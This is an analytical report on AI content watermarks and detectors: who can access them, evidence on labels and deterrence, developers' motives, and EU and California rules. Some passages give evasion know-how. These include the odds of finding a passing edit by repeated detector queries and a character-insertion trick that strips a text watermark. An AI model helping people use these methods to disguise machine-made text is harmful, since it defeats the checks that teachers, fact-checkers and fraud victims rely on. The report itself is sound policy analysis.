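| Detector | Who can use it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID site | Anyone who signs in | Daily limits; no bulk checks; no text |
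| Google's Gemini app | Anyone who signs in | About 10 images, 10 videos and 10 audio files a day |
| Google's cloud service | Selected partners at its launch in May | Intended for businesses |
| OpenAI's web page | Anyone | One image, audio file or PDF at a time |
| OpenAI's programming interface | Developers | Strict rate limits; audio of up to 60 seconds |
| OpenAI's text detector | Approved organisations, including AI research and academic institutions | OpenAI reviews each application |
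| Anthropic's file checker | Anyone | Reads only Content Credentials |
| Anthropic's text detector | Eligible organisations and selected business customers | Private preview; users must apply |
| Meta's and ByteDance's detectors | Anyone | Recognise only the company's own content |
| ElevenLabs' Audio Detector | Anyone with an account | Recognises only ElevenLabs' audio |
| Nvidia's video detector | Anyone, through a demo | Video only |

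Google's ban on bulk checks affects researchers who want to know how much of a platform's content is AI-generated. To estimate the share of watermarked pictures among 10,000 posts, they would need an automated tool, which the site's terms don't allow. The ban hardly affects someone with one suspicious picture. Rijo reports that Google deletes each upload after the check but keeps a digital fingerprint of it for 24 hours.

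OpenAI's programming interface is better suited to this kind of research. According to OpenAI's *Content provenance*, developers can build the checks into their software, and organisations can apply for higher limits. The interface reports the watermark and the Content Credentials separately, so a researcher can see which signal survived. OpenAI forbids repeated queries aimed at removing or evading a watermark.

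Access to text detectors is much narrower. Anthropic accepts applications from regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. It also gives access to some companies that have to check the marks on their own Claude output, and plans to let more users in over time. Google promised text checks as well in its 2025 announcement, but the site it opened to the public accepts only images, video and audio.

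### Should text detectors be public?

In October 2026, OpenAI said it was starting with researchers because text watermarking is an early technology with significant limitations, and people still disagree about how to use it responsibly. The main risk is false accusations, including against students who only had an AI translate or polish their own work. A developer can require approved organisations to learn the detector's limits, but has little control over how thousands of teachers use a public page.

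A public detector would also help people evade detection by letting them test their edits. In OpenAI's test, replacing 10% of the words let 34% of 400-token passages escape detection. A student who makes such an edit can't tell whether it worked. With a public detector, the student could keep trying different synonyms until a version passed:

Average number of attempts = 1 / 0.34 ≈ 3

Chance that at least one of ten attempts passes = 1 − 0.66¹⁰ ≈ 98%

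This assumes that each attempt has the same independent chance of success, which overstates the student's odds, because a strongly watermarked passage stays harder to disguise. Still, a limit of ten checks a day, like Gemini's limit for images, would do little to stop someone with a single passage. It would be a bigger obstacle for a propaganda campaign. Disguising 1,000 posts would take about 3,000 checks, or 300 days with one account, although the campaign could open more accounts.

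Limits on detector checks protect image watermarks better than text watermarks. In Google's tests, SynthID's detector missed 2% of pictures after the harshest combined edits. Someone trying such edits at random would need about 50 attempts on average, which would take five days at ten checks a day. The edits would probably also make the picture look worse. This protection is one reason to make image detectors public while restricting text detectors, although a tool built to remove watermarks may need far fewer attempts.

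The case against restricting access to a detector is that determined evaders don't need it, because heavier rewording usually works without any testing. Restricting access mainly stops people from finding the smallest edit that avoids detection. It also prevents honest users from checking a suspicious text, and a student accused because of a university's test can't repeat that test.

Restricting access to developers' detectors may also push people towards worse tools. Teachers who can't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's detector can still use commercial classifiers, some of which have wrongly flagged most essays by non-native speakers.

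Wider access to ChatGPT's text detector would currently make little difference outside the EU. Rijo reports that in October 2026 OpenAI planned to watermark ChatGPT's text only in the EU, and that developers who use its models in their own products had to opt in. An American teacher with full access would therefore find no watermark in most ChatGPT essays. Anthropic watermarks text from its supported models worldwide, so its decision about who can use its detector affects more people who might want to check a text.

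Developers could reduce both risks by offering the public a less sensitive test, for example one that flags only one human text in a million by chance. Its threshold would be a score of 4.75, so it would still catch most unedited 600-word essays if their watermark is as strong as in the earlier example, where the average score was 8.5. A text that passed this test could still be flagged by the more sensitive one that the developer keeps for approved organisations. But both tests could still flag an essay that a student wrote and then asked Claude to translate.

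## Is there evidence that misuse has fallen?

No published study seems to have tested whether misuse fell after a developer released a detector, or whether people misuse watermarked generators less than unmarked ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by an international group of experts, describes the effectiveness of AI labels and detection tools as mixed. It says watermarks are promising, but that skilled people can remove them or deceive detectors. Its evidence on these tools concerns whether people or software recognise fakes, not how much misuse occurs. In one experiment it cites, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that participants identified from 10.7% to 21.6%.

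Current statistics are too poor to show whether misuse has fallen. Most come from incident databases, which collect individual cases, often from news reports. In the OECD's database, the number of events involving generated content has risen considerably since 2021, but people also generate far more content now. Many victims of fraud are too embarrassed to report it. Detectors may also increase the number of recorded cases, because they help journalists confirm that a picture is fake.

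### A study that could answer the question

OpenAI's adoption of SynthID in May 2026 offers a possible test. Researchers could count harmful fakes made with OpenAI's image generator in the months before and after the change, and do the same for a generator without a watermark:

Effect = (OpenAI after − OpenAI before) − (unmarked after − unmarked before)

Subtracting the change in fakes at the unmarked generator from the change at OpenAI's removes the effect of events that influence both, such as an election. But the result would be misleading if fakes moved from OpenAI's generator to the unmarked one. Suppose each generator produced 100 fakes before the change and would have produced 110 afterwards without it. If 20 of OpenAI's fakes move to the unmarked generator, the counts become 90 and 130. The subtraction gives −10 − 30 = −40, which looks like a success, although the total is still 220.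 The study would therefore also have to count fakes across all generators.

Outsiders would struggle to collect the "before" figures. Screenshots of older OpenAI pictures carry no mark, so only OpenAI might be able to recognise them, using its old classifier or any outputs it has kept. Social media platforms have the rest of the data, including how many people saw each fake, when, and who complained.

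A comparison between countries would be less affected by displacement. OpenAI planned to watermark ChatGPT's text only in the EU, so researchers could compare changes in undisclosed AI essays or fake reviews inside and outside the EU. However, the EU's marking rules also apply to other companies, so OpenAI's contribution would be hard to isolate. Any effect would probably be small, because few people can use the text detector so far.

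A platform could run a cleaner test by scanning uploads for watermarks, labeling a random half of the matches, and comparing views, shares and complaints between the labeled and unlabeled halves. To measure deterrence, it could tell a random half of its users that it scans for watermarks, then compare how many deceptive AI pictures each group uploads.

Such experiments are valuable because most research on labels relies on surveys. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) explains that survey participants report what they would share, while participants on a mock platform actually click and share but know they are in an experiment. Researchers at Hunan University registered a randomised trial of AI labels on a large knowledge-sharing platform for early 2026. But the trial was designed to measure engagement and perceived credibility, not misuse, according to *An Economic Experimental Study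 on the Impact of AI Tags* (2026).

### What labels do to belief

Viewers often learn a detector's result from a label, so experiments with labels can test the last step by which detection could prevent harm. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed each of 7,579 Americans one post with a misleading AI-generated picture. Labels reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. An effect of 0.25 means the average person who saw a label believed the claim about as much as someone at the 40th percentile of those who saw no label.

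The effect depended on the label's wording. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label that mentioned AI and warned that the picture could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34. A watermark detector can automatically support only the "AI-generated" label, because it doesn't detect whether a picture is misleading.

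In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan also measured how labeling some pictures affects the perceived authenticity of unlabeled ones. They showed 877 German Instagram users six real photos and six AI pictures. In the groups that saw labels, three of the six AI pictures had one. An "AI-generated" label reduced a picture's perceived authenticity by 0.27 standard deviations, or about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The perceived authenticity of unlabeled pictures rose by 0.057 standard deviations, or about 0.019 on that scale.

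Some of that gain is welcome, because it was larger for real photos (0.024) than for unlabeled AI pictures (0.011, which could be due to chance). But it also means that a platform that labels only a few fakes may achieve almost nothing. If the effects stay the same at any labeling rate, the average change in belief in AI pictures is:

Change = −0.09 × share labeled + 0.011 × share unlabeled

Average belief doesn't change when the platform labels about 11% of AI pictures, or about 17% if unlabeled fakes gain the full 0.019. Instagram labeled 14% of Indicator's test posts in March 2026, within this range. If a platform labeled 67%, as LinkedIn and Pinterest did, average belief would fall by almost 0.06. The calculation probably overstates the harm from rare labels, since people who seldom see a label have less reason to infer anything from its absence.

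Labels can also make people worse at judging claims overall. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, 1,354 people in the US and the EU rated posts that combined true or false claims with real or AI-generated pictures. They rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI pictures when the pictures were labeled, and 82.1% when they weren't. But as described earlier, labeling also made people worse at judging true claims with labeled pictures and false claims with real photos, and these losses outweighed the gain.

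The study's measure of how well people told true claims from false ones fell from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them. This means someone comparing a true claim with a false one would find the true one more believable about 61% of the time instead of 63%, under the study's assumption that people's impressions follow bell curves. The participants seem to have thought the label was about whether the claim was true, although it described only the picture.

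### Influence that survives a label

A fake can influence people who know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, using a deepfake of a fictional official who admits taking a bribe. Participants rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty). A comparison group watched a real version in which a slot machine drowned out the confession.

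| What participants saw (second experiment) | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| Video with the confession drowned out | −0.29 |
| Deepfake after a warning that it was fake | 0.62 |
| Deepfake after a general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| Deepfake without a warning | 2.14 |

The specific warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect (1.52 of 2.43 points). Each group had only 34 to 48 people, so this estimate is rough. Clark and Lewandowsky also found that the video influenced people who believed the warning. They caution that some participants may have treated the video as part of the fictional story rather than as evidence to judge.

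A larger experiment gave a similar result. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), 1,250 people in the UK read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake in which a witness accused a politician of being the driver. A warning reduced the video's effect, but people who were warned still gave the politician higher guilt scores than people who never saw the video. If deepfake accusations outside the experiment work the same way, a label reduces the damage to the victim's reputation but does not eliminate it.

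Labels seem to do even less against persuasive text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. The arguments moved people's support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Labeling the arguments as AI-written did not significantly change support, perceived accuracy or willingness to share, even though 95% of the people who saw that label believed it.

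The experiment was large enough to rule out a big effect, since its 95% confidence interval extends only to a reduction of 1.73 points, or about 18% of the average persuasive effect. This fits the fact that an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, while a picture is evidence only if the event it shows happened. Gallegos and colleagues corrected factual errors in the messages, so their result may not apply to lies.

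Another survey, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), found that AI labels did make text seem less accurate to a nationally representative sample of UK adults, but that the broader effects were limited. A text detector might therefore do more to help a teacher establish who wrote an essay than to protect voters from AI-written propaganda.

### Whether labels reduce sharing

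Sharing determines how many people a fake reaches, and plain AI labels seem to have little effect on whether people share misleading pictures. In their two experiments, Wittenberg and colleagues found that the labels they tested reduced people's stated willingness to share by an average of 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations, but labels that mentioned only AI generally made little difference. People may share a picture because it is funny or supports their side, whether or not they believe it.

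Labels have larger effects on ordinary posts. *AI labels reduce social media engagement* (Sørensen) describes two online experiments at Copenhagen Business School in which almost 700 participants saw identical posts with different labels. Emotional engagement was about 46 percentage points lower for emotional posts labeled AI-generated than for those labeled human-made, and about 27 points lower for factual posts. Participants were also less willing to like or share posts with AI labels.

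Evidence from real platforms points in the same direction. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared TikTok posts from before and after the platform required creators to disclose AI content. It found that disclosure reduced engagement, mainly because viewers felt less personal connection with creators who seemed to have put in less effort.

*The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2025) compares categories with many AI videos to categories with few on another video platform. Plays and likes of AI videos generally fell after the platform introduced a disclosure policy, but labeled AI videos did better than unlabeled ones. Li and colleagues suggest this is because disclosure reduces distrust, but creators who disclose AI use may also make better videos. The results are preliminary and, like those of the TikTok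 study, measure interest in AI content, not the spread of deceptive content.

If labels shrink creators' audiences, they also give creators a reason to hide AI use. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) found that LinkedIn authors' AI-written or AI-edited posts received more reactions and comments than their other posts. An author who discloses AI use may lose some of that advantage. Automatic detection could reveal AI use without the author's disclosure, but only if viewers notice the labels. Michael Wessel, one of the Copenhagen researchers, told Sørensen that, by Meta's own figures, only about 0.006% of users engage with its AI labels. More people presumably saw the labels without clicking on them, but Wessel says that many platforms deliberately make them easy to overlook.

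### Does the threat of detection deter anyone?

Most of the evidence on deterrence comes from education and concerns classifiers, not developers' own detectors. The only controlled experiment among these studies involved only 21 people. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) asked them to write opinion pieces with a chatbot's help, and warned 12 of them that a detection tool would analyze their text. Both groups copied nearly everything from the chatbot. On a scale where 1 means an exact copy of the chatbot's words, the warned writers scored 0.953 and the others 0.978.

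Tabach set no penalty for AI use, so the warned writers had little to fear. Students whose grades were at stake might react differently. Tabach cites two older studies of plagiarism software, which compares students' work with existing texts. Among medical students, the share of plagiarised work fell from 21% to 2% over successive classes after software and penalties were introduced together. At the University of Botswana, a warning about the software reduced plagiarism only from 20.5% to 16.2%. The difference suggests that penalties matter, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

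A student who weighs the risks would be deterred if:

Chance of getting caught × penalty > gain from cheating

OpenAI's text detector found 92% of unedited passages but only 17% of heavily edited ones. If a teacher checks every essay and acts on every positive result, a penalty 1.1 times the gain from cheating is enough to deter a student who copies without editing, but deterring one who edits heavily takes a penalty almost six times the gain. If the teacher checks one essay in five, the penalties have to be about 5 and 29 times the gain. Deterrence depends on how likely students think they are to be caught, so a detector might deter those who overestimate its abilities.

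Students' experience with current detectors may weaken deterrence. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts, found students who said they had used AI without getting caught and others who said a detector had wrongly flagged their own work. If honest students also risk punishment, students have less reason to avoid cheating.

Large-scale data show no obvious deterrent effect. Turnitin (2026), which sells detection software to schools and universities, reports that about 15% of essays submitted since October 2025 were more than 80% AI-written, up from 3% when it launched its detector in April 2023. Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023) reports that almost 98% of the institutions using Turnitin had switched on AI detection by July 2023.

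This increase doesn't prove that detection failed to deter students. AI models improved and became more popular over the same period, so the share might have risen even more without a detector. Turnitin also used different versions of its detector for the two figures, and some teachers may have allowed the AI use.

*AIDetection* (2025) describes a university writing class that allowed AI if students acknowledged it, a rule that most of them ignored. The teacher flagged essays based on unusual characters and changes in style, and every student flagged for unacknowledged use turned out to have used AI. After the teacher confronted students, they acknowledged AI use correctly in later assignments. But there was no comparison class, and the teacher had also surveyed the students about the rules and corrected their mistakes, so they may have improved because they understood the rules better.

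*To Police or to Guide* (2026), an interview study of university computer science instructors, reports that many turned to supervised in-class exams because AI use in submitted work was too hard to detect. Using AI is much harder on paper exams, whichever model a student prefers.

None of this research covers people who commit fraud or post political fakes from anonymous accounts. Both groups have less to fear from a detector than students do.

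### Do misusers switch to unmarked generators?

Many unmarked generators are available, but nobody seems to have measured how many people switch to them because of a watermark. Rijsbosch and colleagues found no machine-readable mark in 31 of 50 popular image generators in early 2025. Monash Lens reports that many Claude users canceled their subscriptions after Anthropic began watermarking text, but gives no figures. It also describes users who feared that a watermark would make others dismiss what they had contributed themselves, so a cancellation isn't evidence of misuse.

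People can also keep using a watermarked model and run its text through another service that rewrites it. Monash Lens calls such "humanisation" apps a cottage industry. A developer that counts only cancellations would miss these users.

Fact-checkers' archives offer an easy way to look for displacement. Snopes told its readers that practically all of its stories debunking fake images now use SynthID. Researchers could count what share of the fakes in these stories carried the watermark each month. If the share fell while more companies were adopting SynthID, misusers would probably be switching to other models or removing the watermark. To calculate the share, researchers would also need the cases without a watermark, including any in which Snopes didn't mention the check.

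### How quickly do checks follow a fake?

Fact-checkers can publish a check within a day or two, but a fake can spread widely in that time. Snopes identified the McConnell picture as AI-generated on 8 July 2026, according to eWeek. That was a day after the post that Payne cites, but the picture may have been circulating for longer, since that post wasn't necessarily the first.

Fact-checkers examined a fake video of Donald Trump at the Walter Reed military hospital about two days after the first Facebook post listed in their report. Tuquero (2026), in *Facebook users shared a supposed video of Trump at Walter Reed hospital*, lists one post from 19 April and three from 21 April, the day of the check. PolitiFact (2026) reports that Gemini found a SynthID watermark in the clip. The fact-checkers also compared the hospital's logo with its real ones, contacted the White House and looked at Trump's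 schedule.

Gemini's check usually takes moments, so most of the delay must have come from other steps, such as noticing the video and confirming the story. A faster detector would hardly help. Earlier checks would, as a simple model shows. Suppose the number of new views per hour halves every 12 hours. The share of all views that occur before a check at time *t* (in hours) is then:

Share = 1 − 2^(−t/12)

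| Time of the check | Views that have already happened |
|---|---|
| At upload | 0% |
| After 1 hour | 6% |
| After 24 hours | 75% |
| After 48 hours | 94% |

The 12-hour figure is invented, and views of real posts often surge again when a popular account shares them. If the rate of new views halved every 24 hours instead, half of all views would come before a fact-check a day later. Either way, scanning at upload could prevent far more exposure than a fact-check, even if both used the same detector.

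### Harms that detection barely touches

A detector does little for people shown in sexual deepfakes, because a viewer who knows that a picture is fake can still use it to humiliate them. In early 2026, users of X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn photos of real women into sexualised pictures, often in public replies to the women's own posts. Anyone who saw the request and the result could tell without a watermark that AI had made the picture.

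Sexual images are a large part of the misuse of generated media. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had made non-consensual intimate images of them. The report also notes that sexual images of children are harmful even when everyone knows AI made them.

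Live voice fraud does depend on deception, but the victim has to decide before anyone can check whether the voice is real. The report describes executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and ordinary people who sent money to someone imitating a relative. In one study, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Someone who believes their child is calling from a police station won't think to use a detector.

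### Safeguards that act earlier

Developers can also try to prevent harmful content from being made, or make it easier to find the person responsible. The evidence that these safeguards reduce misuse is also limited, and like watermarks, most of them don't constrain people who run an open-weight model themselves.

| Safeguard | How it could reduce misuse | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | The model or a separate program blocks harmful requests or outputs | They block some requests, but users can sometimes get around them or find tools without them |
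| Removing sexual content from training data | The model doesn't learn to make such images well | An effective way to make intimate fakes harder to produce |
| Access only for vetted users | Strangers can't use the riskiest features | The effect on total misuse seems to be unmeasured |
| Consent checks for cloned voices | The speaker has to take part before anyone can clone their voice | The effect on fraud seems to be unmeasured |
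| Tracing content to an account | The developer can ban the user or help the police | Tracing remains difficult, especially with open-weight models |

The assessments of filters, training data and tracing come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It gives no figure for how much any of these safeguards has reduced total misuse, so they lack this evidence, as detectors do.

Filters need fewer things to go right than detectors do, because they don't depend on someone checking a picture in time. In the earlier invented example, 400 of 1,000 harmful items came from covered models, and a detector averted the harm from seven. If a filter blocked half of those 400, and half of the blocked items were then made with another tool, it would still prevent 100.

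A company can check consent by having the speaker read a new sentence aloud and comparing the voice with the sample. This would stop a fraudster who has only a clip from social media, unless they can use another company's tool to imitate the voice reading that sentence. The check happens before the fraudster phones the victim, and so before the victim can make a mistake.

Tracing a picture to the account that made it reduces the anonymity that limits deterrence. Thirty bits are enough to give each of a billion accounts its own number, and the version of SynthID that Google offers partners can hold 136 bits in a picture. A developer could therefore mark each picture with an account number without storing the picture. But this would also let the developer, or a government that can compel its cooperation, identify the maker of any satirical picture. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025)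 notes that watermarks can help identify sources when harm occurs, but that fairly simple methods can remove or forge them. A forged account number could implicate an innocent person.

Filters have trouble catching misuse when the request looks harmless. A picture of a dented car could be for an insurance scam or a driving course, and a filter that refused all such requests would mostly block honest users. OpenAI's safeguards evidently didn't stop someone from making the McConnell picture, but its watermark helped fact-checkers expose it.

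## Were detectors released to reduce misuse, to protect reputations or to meet the law?

Outsiders can't see why a company released a detector, and it may have had several reasons at once. But they can see what the company did, and a company that mainly wants to reduce misuse should act differently from one that mainly wants good publicity. Five questions help to tell them apart:

- Was the detector ready when the generator launched? People can misuse a generator from its first day.
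- Did the developer publish error rates? Users need them to interpret a result, although poor figures bring bad publicity.
- Could the people who needed the detector use it? It can't help a fact-checker or a teacher who has no access.
- Did the developer keep it working for new models? A company gets most of its praise when it announces a tool, and hardly any for maintaining it.
- Did the developer accept a commercial cost? A company that risks losing customers probably wants more than praise.

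A company that only wants to obey the law would probably release a detector close to the legal deadline, and only for the places and media that the law covers.

| Tool | Ready at launch? | Error rates published? | Open to those who needed it? | Kept up for new models? | Commercial cost accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, text | No; the watermark came almost four years after ChatGPT | Yes | The 2023 classifier was; the current detector is for approved organisations | No; there was a gap of over three years | Only in the EU, once the law required marking |
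| OpenAI, images | No; OpenAI announced a DALL·E 3 classifier but held it back | For the classifier | Selected researchers from 2024, everyone from May 2026 | Partly; images from 2025 had only Content Credentials | No clear sign |
| ElevenLabs, speech | Not for its v3 model | For the classifier | Yes | Not for at least ten months | No clear sign |
| Google, images | The watermark dates from 2023, the public check from November 2025 | In a research paper | Not until November 2025 | Yes | No clear sign |
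| Meta, images | Yes, with Muse Image | For research versions | Yes | Too early to judge | No clear sign |
| Anthropic, text | No; the watermark came over three years after Claude | No | Approved organisations only | Yes | Yes, worldwide |

Several developers marked content long before they let the public check it. Google watermarked images for about two years before anyone could test one in the Gemini app. OpenAI had added an audio watermark to Voice Engine, a voice model in limited preview, by May 2024. Its public detection tool didn't accept audio until 31 July 2026, two days before the EU's marking rules took effect. Fact-checkers can't use a watermark that only the developer can detect, though it may help the company's own investigators.

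Some of the best evidence against a purely reputational motive is that OpenAI published figures that make its detectors look weak. It announced that its 2023 classifier caught only 26% of AI-written texts in a hard test, and that its current text detector catches 17% of heavily edited passages. Anthropic explains in detail when its text watermark may fail, but gives no error rates.

By early December 2026, Anthropic had listed 19 Claude models that watermark text, including the old Opus 3. The EU had required companies to mark the output of older systems by 2 December, so the watermarking is weaker evidence that Anthropic wanted to reduce misuse than it would otherwise be.

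### What a watermark costs its developer

The direct drawbacks of a text watermark are small. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's adds no tokens, delay or charge. The larger risk is that customers will dislike it. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) objects to any interference with word choice and complains that Anthropic's first announcement didn't even vaguely describe the method.

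Business customers worry that they could publish a person's writing with an AI mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that this could happen if a press office used Claude only to translate or tidy a release.

Anthropic took this risk worldwide, although EU law didn't require it to watermark text for American or Japanese customers. This may not have been a deliberate commercial sacrifice, because Anthropic says it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. It is still evaluating other approaches. OpenAI limits its watermark by region in ChatGPT, so regional limits are possible for some products. If Anthropic finds a way to do the same and keeps the watermark everywhere, that will be better evidence of its motives than the launch was.

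### The text watermark that OpenAI held back

OpenAI built a text watermark and then left it unused. This case is the most revealing because reporters saw internal documents about the decision. On 4 August 2024, Deepa Seetharaman and Matt Barnum reported in The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had a reliable way to recognise ChatGPT's writing. According to the passage that Language Log quotes, the company had debated the project for about two years and the tool had been ready for about one. One person familiar with it told the reporters that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button".

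The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024), which summarises the Journal's article, reports that the method was 99.9% effective when it had enough text. The summary doesn't explain whether this is the share of ChatGPT texts the detector caught or the share of all texts it classified correctly. The number is believable as a detection rate for long, unedited texts, because Dao and colleagues got the same rate when they rebuilt OpenAI's later method, textGrain, and tested it on 1,000-token texts.

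OpenAI had also surveyed people twice in April 2023, according to the Journal, which Willison (2024) quotes in *4th August 2024*. In one survey, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69% of ChatGPT users expected cheating detection to cause false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't.

Suppose 30% of users would halve their use of ChatGPT if it were the only chatbot with a watermark. OpenAI would lose 15% of its usage. If every chatbot had a watermark, those users couldn't avoid watermarks by switching, and the loss would be much smaller. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others, even if all of them would be content for every chatbot to have one.

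The survey measured what users said they would do, so the real loss might have been smaller. It also doesn't prove that OpenAI cared only about revenue, because if cheats had moved to rival chatbots, OpenAI would have lost customers without reducing cheating. Willison concluded that watermarking was "both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage" as long as other good models lacked it. According to Language Log's slightly more hopeful post, naive cheats would still be caught once such methods were in general use.

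### OpenAI's reasons for waiting

On the day the Journal's article appeared, OpenAI updated an earlier post to say it was prioritizing images, audio and video, which many people considered riskier than text at the time. It also gave three objections to the text watermark.

The first was that someone could evade detection by translating the text or having another model reword it. They could also ask ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then delete the characters, which takes almost no effort. This works because deleting the characters changes the preceding tokens that the detector uses in its calculation.

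This objection was correct, but it can't have been decisive on its own, because OpenAI's current watermark, released in October 2026, also mostly disappears when people reword or translate a text.

The second objection was that the watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. Unlike the trained classifiers, the watermark would correctly identify AI-generated text, but a teacher or employer might still treat legitimate help as cheating.

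OpenAI could have reduced this risk by restricting who could use the detector, as it does now. According to The Decoder, staff had discussed giving it to educators or to companies that help schools identify AI-written work. The company could also have kept the detector for its own investigations of propaganda campaigns. So the danger to non-native writers was a good reason not to make the detector public, but a weaker reason not to watermark at all.

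OpenAI's third objection was that even a low false positive rate produces many errors across a large volume of text. But a developer can set a watermark detector's threshold strictly enough to allow only about one false positive per million texts.

A detector with a stricter threshold needs longer passages. In the earlier green-list example, where 65% of the tokens were green, a text needs about 106 tokens for an even chance of detection at a false positive rate of one in a thousand, and about 250 at one in a million. The extra length would be a problem for social media posts but not for essays, which were the main concern in 2024.

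OpenAI was also studying signed metadata for text, which would produce no false positives. Nothing seems to have come of this idea.

The internal documents show that OpenAI was also concerned about its reputation. In June 2024, according to The Decoder, the company discussed the watermark again and decided to evaluate less controversial alternatives. It wanted a plan by the autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation on the subject, because otherwise its "credibility as responsible actors" would be at risk. Either choice therefore carried a reputational risk, since releasing the watermark could upset users and withholding it could make the company look irresponsible.

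The watermark's weaknesses, the risk to honest writers and the fear of losing users probably all contributed to the delay. When OpenAI introduced a text watermark, the technical problems remained, but its competitors now had to watermark text too.

### Promises without deadlines

On 21 July 2023, the day after OpenAI withdrew its text classifier, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the companies promised to build dependable ways, such as watermarking, for people to recognise AI-generated content.

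The detailed commitments covered only audio and visual content, so OpenAI didn't break them by withholding its text watermark. The companies also committed to tools for checking whether their own systems had made an item, but set no deadline. Google let the public check images in Gemini about two years and four months later. OpenAI released a public image tool after two years and ten months, and Meta did after three years.

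In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and ElevenLabs, promised to work on marking and detecting deceptive AI content in that year's elections. By the US presidential election in November, the only tool in the table above that anyone could use was ElevenLabs' classifier, which had failed when PolitiFact tried it on the fake Biden robocall.

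Outside checks suggest that voluntary promises had limited results. In early 2025, Rijsbosch and colleagues found machine-readable marks in 19 of 50 popular image generators. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS found public detectors for only six of 13 companies. These counts included companies that had promised nothing, so they are better evidence about the industry than about any one signatory. In the earlier survey, marks were much more common among companies with their own image model (8 of 10), which could reflect the promises, larger budgets or the approach of new laws.

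### From a proposal to a legal duty

*Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023) had proposed going beyond promises and making a detector a legal condition of release. An organisation would have to demonstrate a reliable way to detect its model's content before the public could use the model. It would also have to provide a public tool for checking whether the model had generated all or part of any item. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio were co-authors.

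The effect of requiring a "reliable" text detector depends on how "reliable" is defined. If the detector had to recognise reworded text, no current language model would qualify for release. If it only had to recognise long, unedited passages, most could qualify, but the people most determined to deceive would be unaffected. Open-weight models would have trouble meeting either standard.

The EU adopted a less strict rule. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. It has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Lawmakers extended the deadline for older systems from August to 2 December.

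The Commission's code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, describes how companies can comply. Dino Pedreschi, the second author of the 2023 proposal, was one of three chairs of the working group on marking and detection. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show that their own approach is equally good, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. Anthropic says about 190 organisations signed. Information Age lists Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies that agreed to the rules.

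California's AI Transparency Act began to apply at almost the same time, but lawmakers have already amended it. SB 1000, which became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately, replaced the required "AI detection tool" with a "disclosure verification tool". The table compares the current rules with the 2023 proposal.

| | Knott and colleagues' proposal | EU Act and code | California since SB 1000 |
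|---|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Anything a public foundation model generates | Images, audio, video, and text of at least 200 tokens | Images, audio, video |
| When a detector is due | Before release | At launch for new systems; by 2 December 2026 for older ones | Now, for any generator the public can use in California |
| Access | Public | Generally free, for users, authorities and others | Free, with reasonable limits to prevent malicious use |
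| Other companies' content | Not required | A way to connect detectors by 2 February 2027 | Not required |

### What the EU code asks of detectors

The code requires detectors to give clear results and forbids them from keeping the files people submit. Detection must also have low error rates and still work after ordinary changes such as compression, cropping and paraphrasing, or after deliberate attempts to remove the mark. WSGR Data Advisor mentions no numerical limit for the error rates.

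Current text watermarks would not meet the paraphrasing requirement if it were read strictly. In *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI announced its support for the code and asked for rules "flexible enough to reflect the limitations of current techniques". OpenAI was one of hundreds of contributors who had helped develop the code. How regulators interpret "robust" will largely determine whether companies have to improve their detectors or only offer one.

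The exemption for texts under 200 tokens makes technical sense, because OpenAI's detector misses about a fifth of unedited passages even at that length. But the exemption covers most social media posts, short reviews and scam messages, so the law is better suited to catching undisclosed AI-written essays and articles than to catching fraud.

According to WSGR Data Advisor, the code expects detectors to serve end-users as well as authorities. But Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict their text detectors to organisations that apply, so an ordinary reader can't use them to check a suspicious article. Anthropic says its list of eligible groups is consistent with the code.

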